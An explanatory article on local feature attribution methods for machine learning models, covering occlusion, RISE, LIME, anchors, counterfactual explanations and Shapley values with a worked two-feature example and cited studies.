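# Feature attribution and local explanations of machine learning models

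## What does a feature attribution say about a prediction?

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. For example, a model may estimate an apartment's price from its floor area and location, diagnose a disease from the pixels of an X-ray, or classify an e-mail as spam from its words. Some models are short enough to write on one line, but a large neural network can use millions of multiplications to make one prediction, and nobody can follow them from input to output. Feature attribution techniques help explain a single prediction by giving each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution.

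Christoph Molnar gives an invented example in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. One possible attribution assigns +€30,000 to the nearby park, +€10,000 to the floor area of 50 m², €0 to the second-floor location and −€50,000 to the building's ban on cats. These values add up to −€10,000, so they explain only the difference between this prediction and the average, not the whole €300,000. If the apartment were compared only with others that ban cats, the ban's attribution would be zero.

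In symbols, let f be the model, x the input and x′ the reference input: the input, or distribution of inputs, that serves as the comparison. (Many papers call it the baseline.) An attribution is a list of numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, one for each of the d features, and most methods aim for

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′).

This property, called completeness, assumes that f returns a single number, the score. A model that predicts a price already does this, but a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories computes a score for each category. Anyone explaining it has to pick one, such as the score for "bird", either before or after the model converts its scores into probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, includes that choice in the first item of its checklist of what every attribution study should report.

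### Where attribution sits among explanations

A feature attribution is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how the predicted price rises with floor area on average. Some local explanations contain no attribution. One kind is a rule that the prediction will almost always stay the same as long as certain features keep their values. Another is a counterfactual explanation, a changed input for which the model gives a different outcome, such as the same loan application with a smaller loan.

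Most attributions are also post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training and don't change the model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose parts have a known meaning without an explanation method. Linear regression and decision trees are the usual examples, though in another chapter, *Methods Overview*, Molnar would call only the simplest of them "entirely interpretable", such as very sparse regressions and very short trees. In *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, Zhong (2026) finds that some authors distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability", while others use the two words interchangeably.

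A post-hoc attribution is something like a second model of the model being explained, as *Methods Overview* points out, and it can be wrong about that model. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows nine popular methods applied to one photograph of a bird. The nine maps of important pixels differ markedly, although the model and the prediction are the same. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model really behaves for that input, and measuring it takes some care.

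### Who asks, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who want explanations into four groups. Developers know the technology but often little about the subject matter, and want to find and fix faults. Professionals who take a model's advice, such as doctors and bankers, know the subject but often little about the technology, and have to decide immediately what to do with a particular output. Auditors and compliance officers check a system for fairness, robustness and compliance with the rules. The people subject to a decision, such as patients or customers, usually know the least about both the technology and the subject, and want to understand the outcome or contest it.

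People may therefore ask different questions about the same system. A developer may ask whether an image classifier relies on the animal or on a watermark in the corner. A doctor wants to know whether to trust the prediction for this patient. In Zhong's example, a loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model turned them down, whether that was fair, and what would have to change for them to be approved. A list of contributions is relevant to the applicant's first question. It may hint at an answer to the second, if a postcode carries much of the weight, but it is a poor guide to the third. Dhar and colleagues accordingly match gradient-based attributions, a common type, to developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations to professionals, auditors and the people affected. This is a judgement about fit, and whether either kind of explanation helps anyone in practice has to be tested.

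### Attribution and causation

The applicant's third question also combines two claims that are easy to confuse. Attributions concern only the first, which is that the model would have given a different score if this field had contained a different number. Anyone with access to the model can check that by running it. The second claim is that the applicant's chance of repaying the loan would change if their circumstances did.

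A feature can help a model predict an outcome because it causes the outcome, results from it, or shares a cause with it. For example, a genetic mutation may cause a disease, and a symptom results from one. If one archive watermarks its pictures and also supplies most of the pictures of horses, watermarks will predict horses. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that neither ordinary models nor attributions computed on them can distinguish these three kinds of feature, and that human experts who know the field must make that judgement.

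*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two readings can differ. In one of its small artificial systems, a first feature causes a second, which in turn causes the outcome. A model given both features can predict the outcome from the second alone, so SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives the first a low score, even though manipulating it would change the outcome a great deal. In another system, the feature is a consequence of the outcome, and SHAP ranks it high even though manipulating it would not change the outcome. Across eight kinds of synthetic data, where the true effect of every intervention was known, the correlation between SHAP scores and those effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The plain correlation between feature and outcome tracked the effects at least as strongly in every case.

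They also used real data from an experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive a marketing e-mail or none and recorded who then visited the website. They added a column containing the outcome plus some noise. Because of that column, the model they fitted separated visitors from non-visitors almost perfectly, and SHAP ranked the column first. This ranking describes the model correctly and would alert a developer to the leak, but it would tell a marketer nothing about what to change. FADO, the tool that Flaxman and colleagues built for the causal question, did no better. It also gave the added column a large effect, and it estimated the effect of the e-mail itself at about zero.

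Drawing causal conclusions from an attribution requires information that the model does not contain. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, presents an attribution method that requires the user to supply the causal structure among the features. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

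### The linear case, and what breaks it

For one class of models the attribution question has an easy answer. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

The contribution of feature j is its weight times its distance from the reference input,

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ),

and when the reference is a whole dataset, the feature's average takes the place of x′ⱼ. Suppose a linear model adds €2,000 per square metre and the average apartment has 45 m². Then an area of 50 m² contributes 2,000 × 5 = €10,000, as in Molnar's example. An apartment of 40 m² would get −€10,000 from the same weight. Completeness holds automatically, because the constant β₀ cancels when one subtracts f(x′) from f(x). There is also nothing to argue about: a step in one feature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are.

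That last condition fails as soon as features interact, that is, as soon as the effect of one depends on the value of another. The following model is about the smallest that shows the trouble, and it will serve as the running example for the methods in later sections:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂²,

explained at the input (1, 1) against the reference input (0, 0). Each feature is either at its reference value or at its actual value, which gives four corners:

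| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 1 | 6 |

The score rises from 0 to 6, and this increase must be divided between the two features. Alone, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ adds 2, which Deng and colleagues call independent effects. The remaining 3 is an interaction effect, which appears only when both features are present. If x₁ is switched on first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 5. If x₂ is switched on first, it adds 2 and x₁ then adds 4. Nothing in the formula favours either order. Completeness does not settle the division either, because it requires only that the two attributions sum to 6, which allows 1 and 5, 4 and 2, or even 100 and −94.

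Squaring x₂ makes no difference at the corners, where x₂ is 0 or 1, so a method that evaluates the model only there cannot detect the square. A method that also evaluates the model between the corners can detect it, and may split the 3 differently.

However the total is divided among the features, the attributions don't predict what happens if a feature moves further. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 increases the score from 6 to 17, and this increase of 11 is larger than the entire total that was divided. Sarpong and Commey report, among other misreadings in published applied papers, the claim that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. Even the sign of an attribution can be a poor guide to the effect of a further change. In a model of bicycle hire, a warm day's temperature may have a positive attribution relative to the average day, even though a still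 hotter day would lower the prediction.

Whether features interact can also depend on which score is being explained. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted features to get the log-odds and then converts these into a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and each of two features adds 2. The model is linear on the log-odds scale, so each feature contributes 2 in either order. On the probability scale, adding the first feature raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.88, but adding the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98, so whichever feature is added first looks nearly four times as important.

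### Five choices behind every attribution

The model alone does not determine how to divide a prediction among the features, so each attribution method has to add its own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method is free of assumptions, and they classify methods by five choices.

| Choice | What it settles | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model is taken to output when only some features are known | With only x₁ known: f(1, 0) = 1, or an average over likely values of x₂? |
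| Reference input | What the prediction is compared with | From (0, 0) there is 6 to divide; from (1, 0) only 5 |
| Path | The route from the reference input to the actual one | Along the diagonal, or along one edge and then the other? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | Only the corners, or random points around (1, 1)? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backwards through a network, and how each unit shares it out | How does the unit that computes 3·x₁·x₂² split its 3? |

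A method need not make all five. Methods that follow a path need a reference input to start from but no conservation rule, while methods that pass scores back through a network's layers need the rule but no path. Deng and colleagues instead group the same methods into seven families by the formula each uses. Their grouping is more useful for computing an attribution than for identifying the assumptions behind it.

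The reference input is the clearest example of how a different choice changes the question being answered. With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ never changes, so x₂ gets the whole 5. With (0, 0), x₁ should get at least the 1 it contributes on its own. Both attributions are correct for the same model and prediction.

The value function is harder to notice and often matters more. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, as it would if both recorded the same measurement. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, which makes them out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the model's training data. The 1 and the 2 in the table are what the formula returns for these inputs. An attribution that uses them describes the function correctly, but half of its evidence comes from inputs the model will never receive.

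## How can a prediction be explained by changing the input?

Anyone who can run a model can test how its prediction depends on the input by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the two scores. This does not require knowing the model's formula or internal computations, so the same procedure works on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial service that returns only predictions. These methods differ in which changes they make and in what they report, which may be an attribution, a rule or a single altered input.

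### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion replaces one feature with its reference value, leaves the others alone and records how far the score falls:

φⱼ = f(x) − f(x with feature j at its reference value).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered that probability and changed the classifier's top answer to "tennis ball".

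In the running example, the score at (1, 1) is 6. It falls to 2 without x₁ and to 1 without x₂, so occlusion gives the attributions (4, 5). These sum to 9 instead of 6 because removing either feature also removes the interaction effect of 3, which occlusion therefore counts twice. Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose a model returns 1 when at least one of two features is present. If an input has both, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive 0. As Sarpong and Commey point out, occlusion measures what a feature adds when all the others are present and ignores every other combination.

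With images, the user also has to choose the patch size. In an appendix, *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many parts of an image at once, at random, and repeats this thousands of times. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the importance of a pixel λ as the average score over all the masks that leave it visible:

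S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

Here M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and x ⊙ M is the image with each pixel multiplied by its mask value, so pixels where the mask is zero turn black. The estimate of S is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by the score it produced, divided by the number of masks and by the probability that a pixel stays visible.

Masking each pixel independently would work badly, because there are too many possible masks to sample well and scattered changes to single pixels can change a classifier's score a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew masks on a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, kept each cell with probability one half, enlarged the grid to image size with soft edges, and shifted it by a random distance. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Even so, some maps were noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.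 One of the clearer maps explained why a network had found a cow in a photograph of sheep, by showing that the important pixels for "cow" lay on the one black sheep.

In the running example, x₁ is present at two corners, with scores 1 and 6, so its RISE score is the average, 3.5. The corners with x₂ present have scores 2 and 6, so its RISE score is 4. These averages are not contributions, because a third feature that the model ignored would receive 2.25, the average over all four corners, whereas occlusion would give it 0. RISE values therefore rank pixels but have no meaningful zero.

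Other methods search for one good mask instead of averaging over many. Sarpong and Commey describe the "meaningful perturbations" method, which optimises a smooth mask to lower the score as much as possible while hiding as little as possible. Its successor, "extremal perturbations", fixes the size of the hidden area in advance, so the user no longer has to decide how heavily to penalise a large mask.

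### LIME fits a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near the input, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the attribution. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose features that a person can understand. For text, these are the words. For an image, they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The model itself may work on something quite different.
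2. Sample random masks m, each a list of zeros and ones. A zero deletes the word or turns the patch grey.
3. Run the model on each altered input z to get f(z).
4. Weight each sample by its proximity to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ means that only close neighbours count.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted samples, using at most K of the features.

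Steps 4 and 5 amount to solving

minimise over g:  Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(m))² + Ω(g).

The sum measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and here it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. Solving this exactly takes too long, so LIME first selects K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

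Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. For one post, the most important words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

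The four corners of the running example are the four possible masks, so one can do the fit by hand. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce the interaction effect of 3, and least squares spreads it over both coefficients and the constant term. How it does so depends on the weights:

| Weights at (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Surrogate's score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
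| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 3 | 4 | 5.67 |
| 1, w, w, w², with w close to 0 | close to 4 | close to 5 | close to 6 |

In general the coefficients are 1 + 3/(1 + w) and 2 + 3/(1 + w), where w is the factor by which each missing feature reduces a sample's weight. The second row corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.2 if D² is the number of missing features. As the kernel narrows, LIME approaches the occlusion result (4, 5). With equal weights it averages the effect of each feature over the presence and absence of the other. The model and the input are the same in all three rows, and nothing about either identifies the right width. (One special kernel, used without a penalty, gives the Shapley values; this version is called KernelSHAP.)

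Ribeiro and colleagues also stated two limits of their method. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of patches can express the reason. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful, although one can measure how badly it fits the samples.

### What LIME's coefficients mean

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME. They studied the version for tables of numbers, which divides the range of each feature into bins (by default four, with equal shares of the training data) and draws samples from all of them. For each feature, the surrogate's only input is whether the sampled value lies in the same bin as the original.

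They proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients settle near values that one can calculate in advance, given enough samples. As one would hope, each value is proportional to the model's own slope in that feature, so features that the model ignores get zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features ignored, LIME gave about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two matter equally.

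The factor can even be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 in the same experiment, x₂ disappeared from the explanation while x₁ kept a clearly non-zero coefficient. Someone tuning the width could therefore hide an important feature by accident or on purpose. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's score at the explained input generally differs from the model's. An extremely narrow kernel doesn't fix this, because all the samples that still carry weight lie in the same bins as the original input, so the surrogate becomes a constant.

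A linear model is the easiest case because its weights already explain it, so these failures are hard to blame on the model. The proof simplifies LIME slightly by leaving out the penalty and measuring distance between the actual points instead of the yes-or-no versions. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default settings. The earlier positive result for linear models still held, but LIME produced artefacts that could mislead for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do. The results for images are more encouraging. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that the explanations make sense for linear models and simple shape detectors.

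Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same prediction can also disagree. More samples reduce this variation. *GLIME* (2023) proves a general guarantee, but the number of samples it requires grows with 2⁴ᵈ, where d is the number of features, and grows further as the kernel narrows. For ten features, 2⁴ᵈ is about a trillion. In practice, far fewer samples are usually enough. In an experiment in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME was run ten times on each of 100 images, with the same patches but new masks each time. The rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.

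Drawing more samples doesn't help with choosing the kernel width, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls especially hard to tune when there are many features. Recent variants mostly change the samples or the surrogate. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, similar inputs that the model classifies differently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a curve made of joined straight pieces, fitted to samples from a small ball around the input. This method, HF-LIME, imitated the models more closely than LIME did, with less variation. A closer fit is expected from a more flexible surrogate, though, and the drawback is that the explanation is no longer one coefficient per feature.

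### Anchors

A linear explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect "not" to be positive in other reviews too. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed rules with explicit limits. An anchor is a list of conditions that the input satisfies and that almost guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. For that review, the anchor is that "not" and "bad" both appear.

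Two numbers describe a rule A. Let z be a random altered version of the input x, and let f return a class:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A ).

The aim is to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Suppose the running example is a classifier that answers "yes" when the score is at least 2, and the four corners are equally likely. The rule "x₂ = 1" has coverage 1/2 and precision 1, because both corners that satisfy it score at least 2. The rule "x₁ = 1" has the same coverage but precision 1/2. Of these two rules, only "x₂ = 1" is an anchor for (1, 1).

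With many features there are too many rules to check, and each rule's precision is estimated from samples. The search starts from the empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It uses most of its model queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new inputs, or to answer "I don't know". On census data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of the inputs, and all of those predictions were correct. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of the inputs, and 68% of those were correct. After a second explanation, precision was similar (87% with anchors and 90% with LIME). Anchors seem to have helped mainly by making clear when an explanation did not apply.

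Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. When the model gave one person a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features. It shows that the case was close, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

### Counterfactual explanations

An anchor describes what keeps a prediction the same. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter it: "If your income had been €45,000, the bank would have approved the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements for people subject to automated decisions. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Given the input x and a desired output y*, look for the nearest input c that produces it:

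minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) = y*.

They replaced the strict condition with a penalty, minimising λ·(f(c) − y*)² + d(x, c) and raising λ until the output was close enough to y*. The optimisers that train neural networks can do this minimisation if the model's gradients are available. For a model without useful gradients, such as a decision tree, the search has to query the model instead. Repeating the search from random starting points may produce several different counterfactuals, which helps because a person may be able to act on one but not another.

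The distance d determines what "nearest" means. Suppose the running example computes a risk score and a bank rejects anyone above 3, so it rejects (1, 1), which scores 6. If d is the straight-line distance, the nearest input with a score of 3 is about (0.84, 0.61), which changes both features. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest is about (1, 0.55), which changes only x₂. Wachter and colleagues preferred the sum because it tends to change fewer features, and people understand a short list of changes more easily. They also divided each change by the feature's typical spread in the data so that the units of measurement would not affect the result.

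Wachter and colleagues compared the two distance measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled straight-line distance, the closest input that gave an average prediction had a grade average of 8.4, which isn't possible. With the scaled sum, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. Some searches also returned fractional or negative values for race, which was coded as 0 or 1, so they fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closer solution.

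A usable counterfactual needs constraints as well as a distance measure. Some constraints keep it plausible by limiting categories to permitted values and numbers to the range of the data. Others limit it to changes the person could make, so that age can only rise and race stays fixed. Leaving out this second kind can reveal what the model depends on. For two Black students, the counterfactual was a higher exam score and being white, which is useless as advice but proves that the model's score depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

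The search also treats features as independent. It may raise a person's income without changing their occupation, although the two often change together. Wachter and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately, because an accurate causal model is hard to build and even harder to explain to the public.

A practical search also doesn't guarantee that the input it finds is the nearest one with a different outcome. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call the nearest such input a strong counterfactual and any such input a weak one. If a counterfactual is known to be strong, no closer input would have changed the outcome, whereas a weak one gives only the model's output at one additional point.

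### Altered inputs that could not occur

All these methods rely on the model's response to altered inputs, many of which are out of distribution. One example is a photograph of a dog with a grey square over its face. Similarly, a method that changes an apartment's features independently will eventually produce one with 20 m² and five bedrooms. Training did not cover such inputs, so a change in the score may reflect how unusual the altered input is rather than the importance of what was removed.

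Replacing part of an input can even add evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. This also complicates tests that evaluate explanations by deleting pixels. The risk is greater for counterfactuals, because the search looks for inputs that change the outcome. In images, it readily finds adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for a person to see that flip the label without explaining anything. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether a counterfactual comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

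One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. For text, the anchors method replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type. For images, it lays other pictures over the hidden patches, though its inventors admitted that the results were bizarre. Prediction difference analysis, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a refinement of occlusion, uses a second model to estimate which values are likely given the rest of the input, and draws the replacement from those. Image generators can now fill in a plausible background. *Inpainting Insights* tested the stability of two versions of LIME that did this. They scored 0.85 and 0.72 for agreement between runs, compared with 0.89 for ordinary LIME, so the more realistic images did not make the explanations more stable.

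Requiring realistic replacements also changes what the attribution measures. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. When x₂ = 1, the only realistic replacement for x₁ is 1, the value it already had. The same holds for x₂, so the score never changes and both features receive 0, whereas ordinary occlusion gave them 4 and 5. The zeros correctly show that neither feature adds information beyond the other, but they don't show that the formula uses both.

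## How do Shapley values divide a prediction among features?

For the running example, occlusion gave attributions that summed to 9 instead of 6, and LIME's attributions changed with the kernel width. Shapley values always sum to the right total and have no width to tune. They come from game theory, where in 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for the payoff each player in a cooperative game could expect, given what every possible group of players would earn on its own. For a prediction, the players are the features and the earnings are the model's score.

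Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Shapley's solution lets the players join one at a time, credits each with the rise in the total when it joins, and averages over every order of joining. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1 | 5 |
| x₂ first | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

The averages sum to 6. With d features there are d! orders, but what feature j adds depends only on which features are already there, not on how they got there. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

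φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features, what j adds on its own has weight 1/3, what it adds to each single other feature has weight 1/6, and what it adds to both has weight 1/3.

LIME with equal weights also gave (2.5, 3.5). It computes the Banzhaf value, which weights every set S equally and matched the Shapley value here only because there were two features. For the model x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the reference, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

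### What the axioms establish

The usual argument for Shapley's average is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to v(all features) − v(no features). This is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its values.

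(Shapley's original list, which Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, reproduces, has three axioms because it folds the dummy condition into efficiency.)

The proof splits v into simple games, each worth 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. In the running example, v is 1 times the game of x₁ alone, plus 2 times the game of x₂ alone, plus 3 times the game that needs both. Efficiency and dummy assign the whole 1 to x₁ and the whole 2 to x₂, and symmetry splits the 3 equally between them. Linearity means these shares add up, giving 2.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, as before. Every game splits into these simple games in exactly one way, so the axioms determine each feature's share.

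The axioms still have to be accepted, though, and linearity is the least obvious. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Without linearity, one could give every feature that isn't a dummy an equal share, here (3, 3). Linearity does make sense for a model that adds up the outputs of many smaller models, as a random forest does with its trees. It can also be replaced, since *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same value from different axioms.

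Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on Young's work to introduce SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their main condition is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, its attribution must not fall. They also required completeness and zero attribution for missing features, and they treated symmetry as redundant. But a rule that always adds x₁ first gives (1, 5) and satisfies all three of their conditions, so some condition against favouring particular features is still needed.

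A larger gap is that the theorem takes v, a table with one number for each set of features, as given and doesn't specify how to compute those numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways to fill in the table. Each produces its own unique Shapley values, and these can differ greatly from one method to another. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as an argument for any one explanation.

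### What a missing feature means

A player can stay at home, but most models need a number in every slot, so "the output without x₂" has no natural meaning. The running example fills the slot from a single reference input, (0, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it. Some older methods retrained the model on every subset of the features, which explains a whole family of models instead of the one in use. Most current work averages over data in one of two ways:

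interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The interventional version, also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", keeps the known features at their actual values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen rows of the data, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The conditional version, also called "observational" or "on-manifold", averages only over cases that match the known features. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result.

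Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal case where they disagree. X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
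| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only in the third row. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the interventional rule, x₁ still varies freely, so the expected output stays at 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives (0.25, 0.25) for the conditional values and (0.5, 0) for the interventional ones. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the prediction minus the average prediction, and each satisfies all four axioms for its own v.

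Both answers are awkward because (0.5, 0) requires running the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur, and (0.25, 0.25) gives credit to x₂, which the model never uses.

### The dispute over dependent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but this was hard to compute, so their algorithms assumed independent features, which produces the interventional version. Other researchers then set out to remove the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional version. They argued that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. To find out what one input does, one should therefore set its value and leave the others alone, as the interventional average does.

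Sundararajan and Najmi support this view with data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of ten features, yet the conditional values were nonzero for the other seven. They also found that conditional values can depend heavily on the estimation method. If every value in the explained input occurs only once in the data, knowing any single feature picks out that row, so whichever feature joins first gets the entire difference. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Smoothing the data helps, but the right amount is unclear.

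Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty on using the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, its interventional value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero accurately describes the adjusted network's formula, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the predictions were no longer correlated with sex.

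They also tested interventional and conditional Shapley values on artificial outliers. Each data point had 20 noisy readings of one hidden variable, and in the outliers the first five readings pointed the wrong way. A detector identified every outlier. In a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, the interventional explanations failed to give those five readings the highest Shapley values. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The interventional explanations failed because they mix readings from different data points, which creates new outliers that the detector also reacts to. They therefore describe the detector's function accurately but explain poorly why a particular point stood out.

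Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which kind of Shapley value to use depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by each kind of value and reset the top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking was almost certain to do better because the model was linear in the log-odds, where resetting a feature to its average removes exactly its interventional value.

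In their other, more informative experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. Using a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes had a similar effect, so a biologist could also recover more of the genes by changing the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values suit most uses of explanation, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

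Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22. Interventional values depend on the model's output for artificial inputs unlike its training data, and other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but look fair on the artificial inputs. Conditional values depend on which features one counts as players. Suppose a model returns 1 if two independent fair coins, A and B, both show heads, and 0 otherwise. When both show heads, each coin gets 0.375. If one adds a feature C that merely copies B, the conditional values become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. The predictions haven't changed, but A now looks two and a half times as important as B, and B and C together get less than B did before.

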